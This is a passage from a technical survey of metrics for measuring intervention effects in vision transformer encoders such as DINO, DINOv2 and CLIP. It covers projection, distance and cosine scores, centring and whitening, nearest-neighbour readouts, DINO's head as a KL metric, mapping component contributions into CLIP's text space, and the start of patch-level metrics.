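The projection measures only progress along the line. The distance shows less recovery because it also includes the patched point's sideways error of 2.4 units. The cosine depends only on direction, so it would still be 0.6 if the patch produced (6, 0), although the projection would then be 0.72 and the distance would show no recovery. The 0.6 isn't a recovered fraction, because the corrupted vector has length zero and therefore no direction, so there is no starting cosine to subtract.

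Patching head B alone gives a projection of 0.64, and the two heads' projections add up to 1. Their distance scores, 0.2 and 0.4, add up to 0.6. A researcher who wants to say that a head supplies a third of the effect needs the projection or another linear metric. However, the projection doesn't measure movement perpendicular to the line. A patch that produced (−4, 3) would move the representation 5 units and score 0, so it makes sense to report the perpendicular distance too, as a fraction of the line's length (2.4/5 = 0.48 for head A).

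The line also reflects every difference between the two images. If the researcher hides the cat behind a grey box, the direction from corrupted to clean is partly "cat" and partly "no grey box", so a head that detects grey boxes will get credit.

Now suppose the encoder adds (10, 0) to every image's representation. The three points become (10, 0), (13, 4) and (13, 0). The projection and the distance don't change, because they depend only on differences between runs. The cosine to clean is now 0.956 for both the corrupted and the patched run, so the patch seems to do nothing. The recovered fraction from the dot product rises from 0.36 to 39/55 = 0.71. Centring, which subtracts the average representation over a dataset, removes this kind of offset and should be done before using a cosine or a dot product.

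Like KL divergence, the cosine and the squared distance have zero gradient on the clean run, which is a defect for attribution patching. The dot product and the projection have a usable gradient on either run.

### Origins of the dot-product metric

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, introduced the dot product with the clean representation to find which pixels matter to an encoder. Pixel-attribution methods give each pixel $i$ a score $a_i(f_j, x)$ for one output $f_j$ of the model on image $x$. For a classifier, the output is usually the top class. Crabbé and van der Schaar start by weighting every class's scores by its probability:

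$$b_i = \sum_j f_j(x)\, a_i(f_j, x).$$

This would be expensive with 1,000 classes, but many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of functions are the sum of the scores. The weighted sum then equals the scores for a single function,

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde x),$$

where $x$ stays fixed and the method varies $\tilde x$. Nothing in this step requires the outputs to be probabilities. Replacing them with the entries of a representation gives the dot product between the original image's representation and that of the altered image. One run of the attribution method covers all 768 dimensions. For methods whose scores add up to the model's output, the pixel scores add up to the squared length of the representation, minus a constant baseline.

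Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by noting that an inactive neuron with a typical activation function is at or near 0, so it gets no weight. This argument is weaker for a ViT, because LayerNorm's output takes both signs and 0 doesn't mean "inactive". An entry that equals 3 on every image gets a weight of 3 even though it carries no information about the image being explained. Centring also fixes this problem.

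They tested the method on three small encoders: a denoising network for handwritten digits, a network for heart recordings, and a self-supervised ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. They masked the highest-scoring inputs and measured how far the representation moved in Euclidean distance. It moved much further than when they masked random ones, and an attribution method called Integrated Gradients worked best on all three encoders. The test shows that the scores find inputs with a large effect on the representation, but not that this effect matters for anything else, because it only measures distance in the representation.

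A second experiment compared encoders trained on the digits for reconstruction, denoising, filling in missing parts, and classification. The pixel maps from any two encoders had correlations between 0.31 and 0.44, which Crabbé and van der Schaar compare to the agreement between where two people look in the same picture. The classifier's maps differed from the others no more than the others differed from each other. So an encoder's label-free map depends a good deal on its training task, and a map from one encoder is weak evidence about another.

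Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CEIR*, used the same dot product to attribute a compressed image representation to named concepts instead of pixels.

### Reference images and foil images

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that similarity to the image's own representation may mean little to a person. If removing a head makes a dog photograph "less like itself", the head could be detecting dogs, grass, or the lighting. They also object that features can score well when they only separate the image from meaningless noise in the representation space. They instead choose a set of reference images, the corpus, and a set of foils, and score the average cosine with the corpus minus the average cosine with the foils.

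They prove that this equals the dot product of $\hat z$ with one fixed vector, the average unit vector of the corpus minus that of the foils. A head's direct effect is therefore the dot product of its output with that vector, divided by $\lVert z \rVert$. The vector points in nearly the same direction as a mean-difference probe, so this metric would also give a head that detects savannas a positive score for zebras.

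Lin and colleagues tested the idea on pixels. They ranked each image's pixels under four scores and ran the same kind of insertion and deletion tests as Izadi and colleagues, tracking the probability that a separately trained linear classifier assigned to the corpus's class. The table shows their results with RISE, an attribution method that masks random regions of the image. A good ranking has a high insertion value and a low deletion value.

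| Score | ImageNet, corpus from the image's own class: insertion | Deletion | CIFAR-10, corpus from another class: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| The image itself minus foils | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Corpus alone | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Corpus minus foils | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

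When the corpus came from the image's own class, the corpus without foils did no better than the image itself, and the improvement came from subtracting the foils. When the corpus came from another class, similarity to the image itself did worse than a random order. That makes sense, because the pixels that make a dog photograph resemble itself are evidence against "cat". The corpus-minus-foils score wasn't always best. With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, its insertion value was 0.386, against 0.403 for similarity to the image itself.

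Lin and colleagues used 100 corpus images per class, but found similar results with 20 or more and sometimes got good results with one. They drew 1,500 random foils, and varying that number made little difference. For CLIP, they replaced both sets of images with captions, which turns the metric into the prompt pair. On a photograph of a bee on a flower, contrasting "bee" with "flower" picked out the bee.

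They also note that the method can't explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about. A researcher can check for this before patching anything by computing the clean encoder's scores for held-out corpus and foil images and seeing whether the scores separate the two sets.

Published uses of either score on a ViT's internal components, rather than its pixels, are hard to find. Several papers since 2025 use simpler measures. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which learns dictionaries of features for DINOv2's CLS token, reports variance explained, on the grounds that vision transformers don't produce outputs sequentially as language models do. The closest continuation of Crabbé and van der Schaar's work, *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025), traces a test image's position in the representation space to the training images that influenced it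 most.

### Nearest neighbours

Another way to interpret a representation is to look at which images have representations close to it. The researcher encodes a bank of images once with the unmodified encoder, then finds the test image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the bank before and after the intervention. The score can be the share of neighbours that stay the same, which requires no labels. If the bank is labelled, the score can also be the share of neighbours from the correct class, or whether a vote among them gives the correct class.

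Caron and colleagues used the labelled version to evaluate DINO, partly because linear-probe accuracy varied a lot with the learning rate. The vote needs no training, and $k = 20$ worked best in most of their runs. The ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches reached 76.1% on ImageNet with the vote and 78.2% with a linear probe, so the vote recovers most of the class information that the probe can find.

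Like accuracy, neighbour agreement changes in steps. With $k = 10$, an image's score can only change by tenths, and a component may shift the representation noticeably without replacing any neighbour. The metric therefore works better as an average over many images, and it can't be used for attribution patching.

The researcher has to decide whether to encode the bank again after the intervention. Keeping the clean bank is like using a frozen probe, since a shift common to all images can change a test image's neighbours. If the bank is re-encoded, it shifts along with the test image, much as a retrained probe adapts to the shift. The choice of readout also matters. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports a case in which a probe lost 18.9 points and a nearest-neighbour score lost only 0.6.

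### Distances have no sign

The distance from the clean representation grows whether an intervention helps or harms the model. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP model one at a time and measured how well the model could still match images with texts. Some removals improved the results, the best by 1.2% in mean recall, and removing all such heads together improved them further. A researcher using the distance would conclude that each of these heads must be kept, and the score would be larger the more the head had been hurting performance.

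The projection is signed, because a patch can move the representation away from the clean run as well as toward it. But it measures agreement with the clean run, so if the clean run made a mistake, restoring that mistake also counts as recovery.

### Large changes that no later use reads

How far a representation moves is a poor guide to how much downstream performance changes. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers in small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models after every layer and compared the patch features with the clean ones. In DINOv2, using registers from other images lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.952, but segmentation accuracy only fell from 71.3% to 71.2%. Setting the registers to zero lowered the cosine by about the same amount in both models, to 0.605 in DINOv2 and 0.584 in DINOv3, but segmentation accuracy fell by 9.6 points in DINOv2 and by 30.9 in DINOv3.

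A cosine of 0.952 is hard to interpret without a scale. If two unrelated images typically have a cosine of 0.9, then 0.952 means that about half of the image-specific part has been lost. If they typically have a cosine of 0.1, little of it has. The average cosine between the clean representations of different images gives the lower end of the scale and takes seconds to compute from the stored features.

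Language models provide some evidence on when a distance can substitute for an effect on the output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured both the squared error and the KL divergence of the model's predictions. Among autoencoders that differed only in size, the two measures followed a clean power law. Between types of autoencoder, the new type's advantage was larger in KL divergence than in squared error. So distance may be safer for ranking versions of the same thing than for ranking different things, such as attention heads in different layers.

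### Centring, scaling and whitening

Distances and dot products add up over dimensions, so the dimensions with the largest values dominate. Siméoni and colleagues found a few such dimensions while training their 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 models. These dimensions had high values on every patch and every image. The values grew with depth to a maximum in the output layer, and kept growing during training.

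Suppose one of 768 dimensions has the value 50 on every image and the others have magnitudes around 1. The squared length is then about 2,500 + 767, and two images with nothing else in common have a cosine of 2,500/3,267 = 0.77. All differences between images are squeezed into the range from 0.77 to 1. Centring removes the constant. Siméoni and colleagues recommend either principal component analysis or batch normalisation, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation.

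Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 10 over the dataset and another has 0.1. If head A changes the first by 5 and head B changes the second by 0.3, head A's effect is about 17 times as large in raw distance. In standard deviations, head A's change is 0.5 and head B's is 3, so head B's effect is 6 times as large.

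Whitening extends the scaling to correlated dimensions. With $\mu$ the average representation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, both measured on clean runs, the whitened representation is

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu),$$

and its dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance. The cost is that whitening also enlarges directions in which the encoder hardly varies, and these may be mostly noise. For 768 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has 295,296 distinct entries, so a few hundred images aren't enough to estimate it. Common remedies are to add a small constant to every variance, or to keep only the leading principal components.

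Each of these choices can affect the score. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (2025) found that standardising DINOv2's features with precomputed statistics made clustering worse, although earlier work had recommended this for other encoders. If a component's rank changes between raw and whitened distance, it makes sense to report both.

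Long tokens can dominate a total in the same way. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on several vision encoders and reports both the fraction of variance unexplained and the cosine between the original and the reconstruction. Averaged over all tokens, they rank the encoders differently:

| Encoder | Variance unexplained | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.911 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.923 |
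| DeiT3-S | 0.123 | 0.941 |

Lower is better for the first number and higher is better for the second, so DINOv2 is the best of the three on the first metric and the worst on the second. Its outlier tokens are a likely reason. If 2% of tokens are ten times as long as the rest, as in the DINOv2 models without registers that Darcet and colleagues studied, they make up about two thirds of the total squared length. The autoencoder reconstructed DINOv2's outliers almost perfectly, leaving 0.001 of their variance unexplained. This lowers the total error but has little effect on the cosine, which weights every token equally.

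### Random components of equal norm

One baseline for a component's score is the score of a random vector of the same length. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. If the corrupted-to-clean line has length 5 and a head's contribution changes by a vector of length 2, a perfectly aligned head would score 0.4 and a random vector about ±0.014. A score of 0.05 is therefore probably not due to chance.

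This baseline is useless for direct effects measured by Euclidean distance. Adding any vector of length 2 moves the clean representation by exactly 2 (with LayerNorm's scale held fixed), so a random vector of the same length as the head's output always gets the same score as the head. Ranking heads by their direct effect on the distance is therefore the same as ranking them by the length of their outputs. The baseline becomes informative when the researcher adds the random vector at an earlier layer, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than others.

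Random directions are also too easy to beat, because real features occupy far fewer dimensions than the vector has. Parodi and colleagues estimated that an image's patch features effectively occupy about 13.5 of the 384 dimensions in a small DINOv2 model, and only 4 in DINOv3. A random vector confined to 13 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.28 with a fixed direction in the same space, compared with 0.05 in the full 384. A stricter baseline takes the same head's output on an unrelated image and rescales it to the right length. Parodi and colleagues used noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations for a similar purpose.

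*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared learned autoencoder features in DINOv2 with random vectors. Among 491,520 of each, 479 autoencoder features and 6 random vectors matched a broad concept almost perfectly.

### DINO's training head as a metric

DINO's training head ends in a softmax, so a researcher can compute a KL divergence from its output. Caron and colleagues used a three-layer MLP with a hidden size of 2,048 and scaled its output to length 1. A final linear layer, whose weight rows are called prototypes, then produces $K$ scores. The public DINO code sets $K$ to 65,536 by default, and the full checkpoints include both the encoder and the head. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) studied a pretrained DINO ViT-B/16 with its head, so the experiment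 is feasible at least for that model. The public DINOv2 release seems to contain encoders and task classifiers but not the training heads.

The computation has four steps:

1. Load the encoder and the head from the same checkpoint. The head must come from the same copy of the network, the student or the teacher, as the encoder.
2. On the clean run, compute the $K$ scores $h(z)$, subtract the centre $c$, divide by a temperature $\tau$, and apply a softmax to get $p^{\text{clean}}$.
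3. Intervene, run the remaining layers and the head, and compute $p$ with the same $c$ and $\tau$.
4. Record the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^{\text{clean}}$, with the same formula as for class scores.

The centre is a running average of the teacher's scores, so a researcher who doesn't have it can estimate it by averaging $h(z)$ over many images. The researcher also has to choose a temperature. Caron and colleagues used 0.1 for the student and raised the teacher's from 0.04 to 0.07. If two prototypes' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 0.1, and 4.2 times as probable at 0.07.

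This metric needs no labels, and it weights each change in the representation by how much it alters the output used in DINO's training loss. No published study seems to score interventions this way, so the metric's behaviour must be inferred from what others have found about the head.

*DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) found that many of the prototypes are near-duplicates, so the categories are less varied than their number suggests. Ten identical categories contribute the same to the divergence as one category with ten times the probability, but they give that category ten terms in the softmax. The value of $K$ also has no natural meaning. A pathology model, *TVT-PAPD* (2026), uses 8,192 outputs, and in *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025), a modified form of DINO with about 2,000 came within 0.2 points of the original's nearest-neighbour accuracy.

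The more serious doubt is that the head may learn to treat objects that appear together as similar. Aubret and colleagues estimate that with standard settings about 15% of the crop pairs that such training matches show different kinds of object, such as a mug and some food. To test the effect, they cut single objects out of their backgrounds and compared the similarities between categories with how often those categories occur together in ordinary scenes. On their COCO-based set, the rank correlation was 0.09 for DINO's backbone, 0.334 for the head's second linear layer and 0.139 for its third. On a set based on another scene collection, ADE20K, the third layer had the highest correlation.

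If this holds for the $K$ outputs, a head that distinguishes forks from spoons may hardly change the divergence, while one that distinguishes kitchens from beaches may change it a lot. Someone studying fine categories would then get a misleading ranking from the model's own training output. To see how serious the problem is, one could replace a fork in a set of images with a spoon, then with a surfboard, and compare the divergences.

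The method also doesn't carry over to every encoder. *DINOv2* (2023) trains one head on the CLS token and a separate one on the patch tokens, so scoring a patch would require the second. Some newer methods have no softmax distribution to compare. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) replaces DINO's softmax comparison with a Euclidean one on normalised features. *CI-JEPA* (2026) explains that I-JEPA also minimises a distance, between the predicted and target representations of hidden patches. Euclidean distance on patch features is close to the quantity that I-JEPA's training reduced, though the loss compares the output of a separate predictor with the target, not two outputs of the same encoder.

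## Translating an encoder's components into CLIP's text space

A distance between representations measures how much an intervention changed an encoder's output, but not what kind of information changed. In CLIP, we can describe the change using text vectors, but DINO and supervised ViTs have no text encoder. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) split an encoder's final representation into the direct effects of its components, learn linear maps from these to CLIP's image-text space, and compare the mapped effects with CLIP's text vectors.

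### Splitting the representation automatically

In a plain ViT the CLS vector is a sum over heads and MLPs. Other encoders complicate the sum. Swin restricts attention to windows of the image and merges patches between stages, MaxViT includes convolutions, and some models average the patch tokens at the end. To avoid a new derivation for each architecture, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote RepDecompose, a function that works on the computation graph, the record of operations that a deep learning library keeps so that it can compute gradients. It does the following:

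1. Start at the operation that outputs $z$ and move backwards.
2. At a linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication, decompose the input first, then apply the operation to each term separately.
3. At an operation that adds things up, such as a residual connection or a sum over heads or tokens, keep the summands as separate terms.
4. At a nonlinear operation, such as an MLP's activation function, stop and return its output as one term.

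For example, if $z = W(a + b)$, where $a$ comes from a head and $b$ from an MLP, the function returns $Wa$ and $Wb$, which add up to $z$. It treats LayerNorm's scale as a constant. It also cuts the graph at each component's input, so the results leave out a head's influence through later layers.

The number of terms grows quickly, so Balasubramanian and colleagues kept only the heads and MLPs from the last few layers. For DeiT (a supervised ViT), DINO and DINOv2, that means 5 blocks, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 65 components, plus one vector for everything earlier.

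### One linear map per component

The second step, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each contribution $c_i$. The mapped contributions should add up to a vector that points the same way as $z_{\text{CLIP}}$, CLIP's embedding of the same image. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I \rVert_F,$$

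where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ is 1/768. Training needs images but no labels or captions.

The cosine term constrains only the sum of the mapped components. If two heads write the same vector on every image, many different pairs of maps fit CLIP equally well, just as equally accurate zebra probes could assign credit differently. A head's description would then depend on the training run.

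The penalty limits this freedom. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 along a "shape" direction and by 1 along a "texture" direction. A map that stretches texture fivefold would make this shape head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that if $u$ is no longer than $v$, then $f_i(u)$ is no longer than $f_j(v)$, whether $i$ and $j$ are the same component or not. Two vectors of equal length satisfy the condition in both directions, so their mapped versions must also have equal length. Every map must then stretch every vector by the same factor, so each map is a rotation or reflection times a constant: $f_i^\top f_i = kI$. We can set $k$ to 1 because the cosine ignores overall scale.

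Real maps can only approximate this. DeiT-Base has 768 dimensions, while the text space of a standard ViT-B/16 CLIP has 512. If the maps targeted that space, each one has to send at least 256 dimensions to zero, and any feature in those dimensions is lost. The two terms of the loss can also conflict. For example, if DINO encodes colour strongly and CLIP encodes it weakly, matching CLIP requires shrinking colour, which a rotation cannot do.

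### Checking the labels against DeiT's own classifier

DeiT has an ImageNet head, so its components can be described without CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on each component with the head's 1,000 class rows in place of sentences, which gave ten class names per component. Then they mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the 1,000 class names, and counted how many of the ten names matched.

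| Alignment | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One map shared by all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten names would match at a rate of 0.01, so the maps carry information. But at the observed rate of 0.185, fewer than two names in ten match the reference. A single label from this method is a guess about the component, and a researcher should test it before relying on it.

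The exact match rate is somewhat harsh because it gives no credit for near-synonyms. For one component, the reference list was mostly furniture and rooms, including "wardrobe", "library", "shoji screen" and "bathtub". CompAlign's list included "filing cabinet", "bookstore", "shoji screen" and "bathtub", but also "red wolf", "snorkel" and "Norwich Terrier". The indoor theme is still recognizable, but a reader without the reference list would not know which names to discard. Each of TextSpan's choices also affects the next, so one early disagreement can change the rest of the list.

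Other details suggest that labels may be less reliable for encoders besides DeiT. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the training settings on DeiT and reused them for the other models, none of which got this test. They report no error bars, and the penalty's gain over separate maps is 0.3 of a name per component. They also trained the maps on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and computed the component scores on the same split. With 66 maps, each output dimension has 66 × 768 = 50,688 weights, enough in principle to fit every image. The cosine distances are therefore hard to interpret unless they were measured on images not used to train the maps. Training the maps on a different set would resolve this problem.

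### Scoring a component for a feature

Instead of giving each component one label, Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pair of component and feature, where a feature is something like colour, pattern or location:

1. Describe the feature with a few examples. For pattern, these are "spotted pattern", "striped pattern", "polka dot pattern", "plain pattern" and "checkered pattern".
2. Embed them with CLIP's text encoder and make the resulting vectors perpendicular to each other.
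3. For many images, take the dot product of each vector with the mapped component and with the mapped whole representation.
4. For each vector, compute the correlation between the two across images, then average the correlations.

A high correlation shows that a component tracks a feature, but not how much the component adds. Suppose the whole representation scores 4, 1, 3 and 0 for "striped" on four images. A head that contributes 2, 0.5, 1.5 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with those scores, and so does a head that contributes 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 and 0. A researcher can measure how much each component adds by dividing its covariance with the total score by the variance of the total score. This gives 0.5 and 0.01 here, and the shares of all the components add up to 1.

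Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the score by comparing its ranking of components with a second ranking based on correlation. For each component and word, they computed the correlation across images between the component's similarity to the word and CLIP's own similarity to that word. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Colour | Texture | Animal | Person | Location | Pattern | Shape | Mean |
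|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| DINO | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The two rankings of DINOv2's components are consistent for animals and locations, but much less so for shape. Both use the same mapped contributions, and the comparison relies on CLIP. Agreement between them therefore shows that the score fairly summarizes how CLIP would rank the mapped components, but it can't reveal an error in the maps.

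The paper's main finding is that many components encode the same feature. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT's components to search ImageNet for "forest" and "beach", a large fraction of the components returned relevant pictures. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded weakly to every feature, but combinations of them encoded features well. Ranking the components by score and ablating them in growing groups therefore makes more sense than ablating them one at a time.

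Encoders differ in how widely their heads share information. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) studied a subspace that makes it harder to find objects from the last block's attention keys (the vectors that determine which positions attend to which). In DINOv2-B, every head had 44–66% of its key energy in this subspace. In DINOv3-B, five heads had 68–85% and the other seven had 36–46%. The keys of the least affected head were enough to find objects well in DINOv3 but not in DINOv2.

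### Ablating layers from the end

Balasubramanian and colleagues also replaced the layers' direct contributions with their dataset averages, one layer after another from last to first, and tracked ImageNet accuracy. For CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy dropped to zero after they replaced the contributions of the last few layers. For DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced those of more than half of the layers. MaxViT's accuracy hardly changed when they replaced those of its last four layers.

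The second group trained on ImageNet, and the paper concludes that such models redundantly encode task-relevant features across layers. DINO is the informative case because it trained on ImageNet's images without their labels, and its accuracy still declined gradually. But CLIP and DINOv2 also trained on far larger datasets, and six models are too few to separate the effect of the images from that of scale or training method. Accuracy may also exaggerate the contrast, because a model with wide margins between classes can lose the evidence from several layers before its top class changes.

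Redundancy between layers matters when comparing component scores across encoders. A late head in DINO may look unimportant because earlier layers supply the same evidence, while earlier layers in DINOv2 do not do this for a similar head. The first few layers had little direct effect in any of the models.

### What CLIP can express and what the map learned

A text score for a DINO head depends on DINO, on CLIP and on the map between them. CLIP's text space may be poorly suited to describing what DINO encodes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO models with the same architecture, data and settings, and found that CLIP captured high-level content such as object categories and text, while DINO was more responsive to colours and styles. Training a map only to reproduce CLIP's embedding does little to preserve distinctions that CLIP ignores.

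Kim and colleagues make a similar point in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, where they avoided CLIP and had people annotate about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features. Some middle-layer features responded to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points, concepts that few preset word lists would include.

The map can also create similarity that the encoder doesn't have. Evidence comes from model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) stitched models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into ImageNet-trained models. Successful stitching therefore doesn't prove that two networks represent the same information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model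 Stitching* (2025) attributes part of the problem to testing only the forward direction, from one model's representation to the other's output. CompAlign's near-rotations have less room to create structure than an unconstrained map, but the CompAlign paper doesn't test this. Training the same maps on an encoder with random weights would show how many plausible labels come from the map alone.

Balasubramanian and colleagues reply with an experiment that uses the maps only to choose components. For each feature, they picked the components whose score for it most exceeded their score for any other feature, and added up those components' unmapped vectors. They then searched for images with similar sums. For a leopard-print handbag, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, and searching with the "fabric" components returned bags in a similar glossy material. Since the search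 takes place in the encoder's own space, the specialization must already exist there.

The examples are persuasive but selected. The number of components was tuned separately for each image so that the results would look related to the reference but not too similar overall.

Their Waterbirds experiment is stronger evidence because it measures an effect on classification. They replaced each of the ten components most specific to location, and not to birds, with its average. The table shows percent accuracy before and after this change.

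| Model | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |

DINO's accuracy on water birds over water fell from 98.5% to 94.4%, as expected if the ablated components carried the background. DINOv2 had little room to improve. The paper gives no result for ablating ten random components. In Gandelsman and colleagues' version of this experiment, ablating random heads produced about 10 of the 25 points gained, so ablating random components might also have produced some of DINO's 11-point gain.

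### Testing whether a label affects the prediction

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, raise the further objection that aligning a whole image representation with CLIP names what is visible, which may not be what drives the prediction. For example, Text-To-Concept, an earlier method with a single map, explained a "cat" prediction with the word "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, instead synthesizes an image that strongly activates the neurons behind the prediction and translates that image.

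Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, turn the objection into a measurement. With $h(z) = Wz + b$ as the map to CLIP and $t$ as a text vector, they find the direction in the encoder's own space that most increases the similarity to the text, and scale it to length 1:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}, \qquad v_t = \nabla_z \cos(h(z), t).$$

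The influence of the text on class $c$ is $\nabla_z \ell_c \cdot \hat v_t$, the rate at which the class logit rises as the representation moves along $\hat v_t$. A negative value means that adding more of the named concept lowers the logit that the text is supposed to explain. The table shows how often each method's top label had a negative influence, over 1,000 ImageNet images with 130 candidate descriptions each.

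| Method | Supervised ViT | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 27.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace, which picks by influence | 0.7% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace is almost guaranteed the best score because it selects labels using the same quantity that the table reports. The other methods' failures are more informative. On DINO, the label with the highest CLIP similarity to the image lowered the class score about half the time. These tests concern whole representations, but the same calculation applies to a component if $h$ is replaced with the component's map $f_i$ and $z$ with $c_i$.

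The high rate for random descriptions needs explaining because a language model and a vision-language model wrote them to fit the class or the image. CLIP's text and image vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so moving towards any text may partly mean moving away from all images. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this separation by subtracting the average image vector from image vectors and the average concept vector from concept vectors.

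Canizales and colleagues also learn a map back from CLIP, and they test concepts by erasing them from the representation. They look for the smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased, and the smallest set whose erasure changes it. For some ship images, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction. Searching over sets can detect concepts that matter only together, which testing one concept at a time would miss. They tried the method on CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, but not on a self-supervised ViT.

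Synthetic images allow a method's labels to be checked against a known answer. *TextCAM* (2025) rendered red and blue cubes and balls and trained a shape classifier and a colour classifier on the same frozen encoder. For a red ball, the correct word is "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. The method chose correctly every time, though choosing from six words is an easy test. The same design with a few hundred words would measure how often CompAlign's labels are right on DINO, which has no built-in head to use as a reference.

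### Text alignment without CLIP

Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder for DINOv3 that offers an alternative to CLIP's vocabulary. It follows a method called dino.txt, which also exists for DINOv2. *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes the image side as joining the CLS token with the average of the patch tokens. The text vectors are trained on DINO's own features, so no other image encoder is needed to connect the two, but the transformer layers added on top make it impossible to separate direct effects as CompAlign does.

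*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects vision encoders to a language model and reads the image tokens through that model's sparse autoencoder features. With the small language model Gemma-2-2B, the features activated on the right image location with an accuracy of 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA and 0.201 for CLIP. CLIP's accuracy rose with larger language models, so the score here also depends on the choice of language model used for translation.

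*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares encoders without translating between them. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of words within the vision model, does the same within a text encoder, and checks whether the same words are related in both. A researcher could run this check before training any map into CLIP's space. If DINO's own directions for "striped" and "spotted" are unrelated, a CLIP-based "pattern" score for its heads deserves little trust.

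## Scoring effects on patch features

Most of the metrics so far use the CLS token or some other summary of the whole image. Many applications of self-supervised encoders use the patch tokens instead, for example to outline objects, estimate depth or follow something through a video. A metric on the CLS token can miss changes that matter for these applications. Late in DINOv3's training, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. ImageNet accuracy from the CLS token fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%, while the segmentation score on ADE20k, a dataset of labelled scenes, rose from 50.3 to 55.7.

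### Three patch-level metrics

To score segmentation, a researcher trains a linear probe that assigns a class to each patch token, then applies it to the patch tokens after the intervention. The usual score is the mean overlap, or mIoU (mean intersection over union). For each class $c$, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{patches correctly labelled } c}{\text{patches that are } c \text{ or that the probe labels } c},$$

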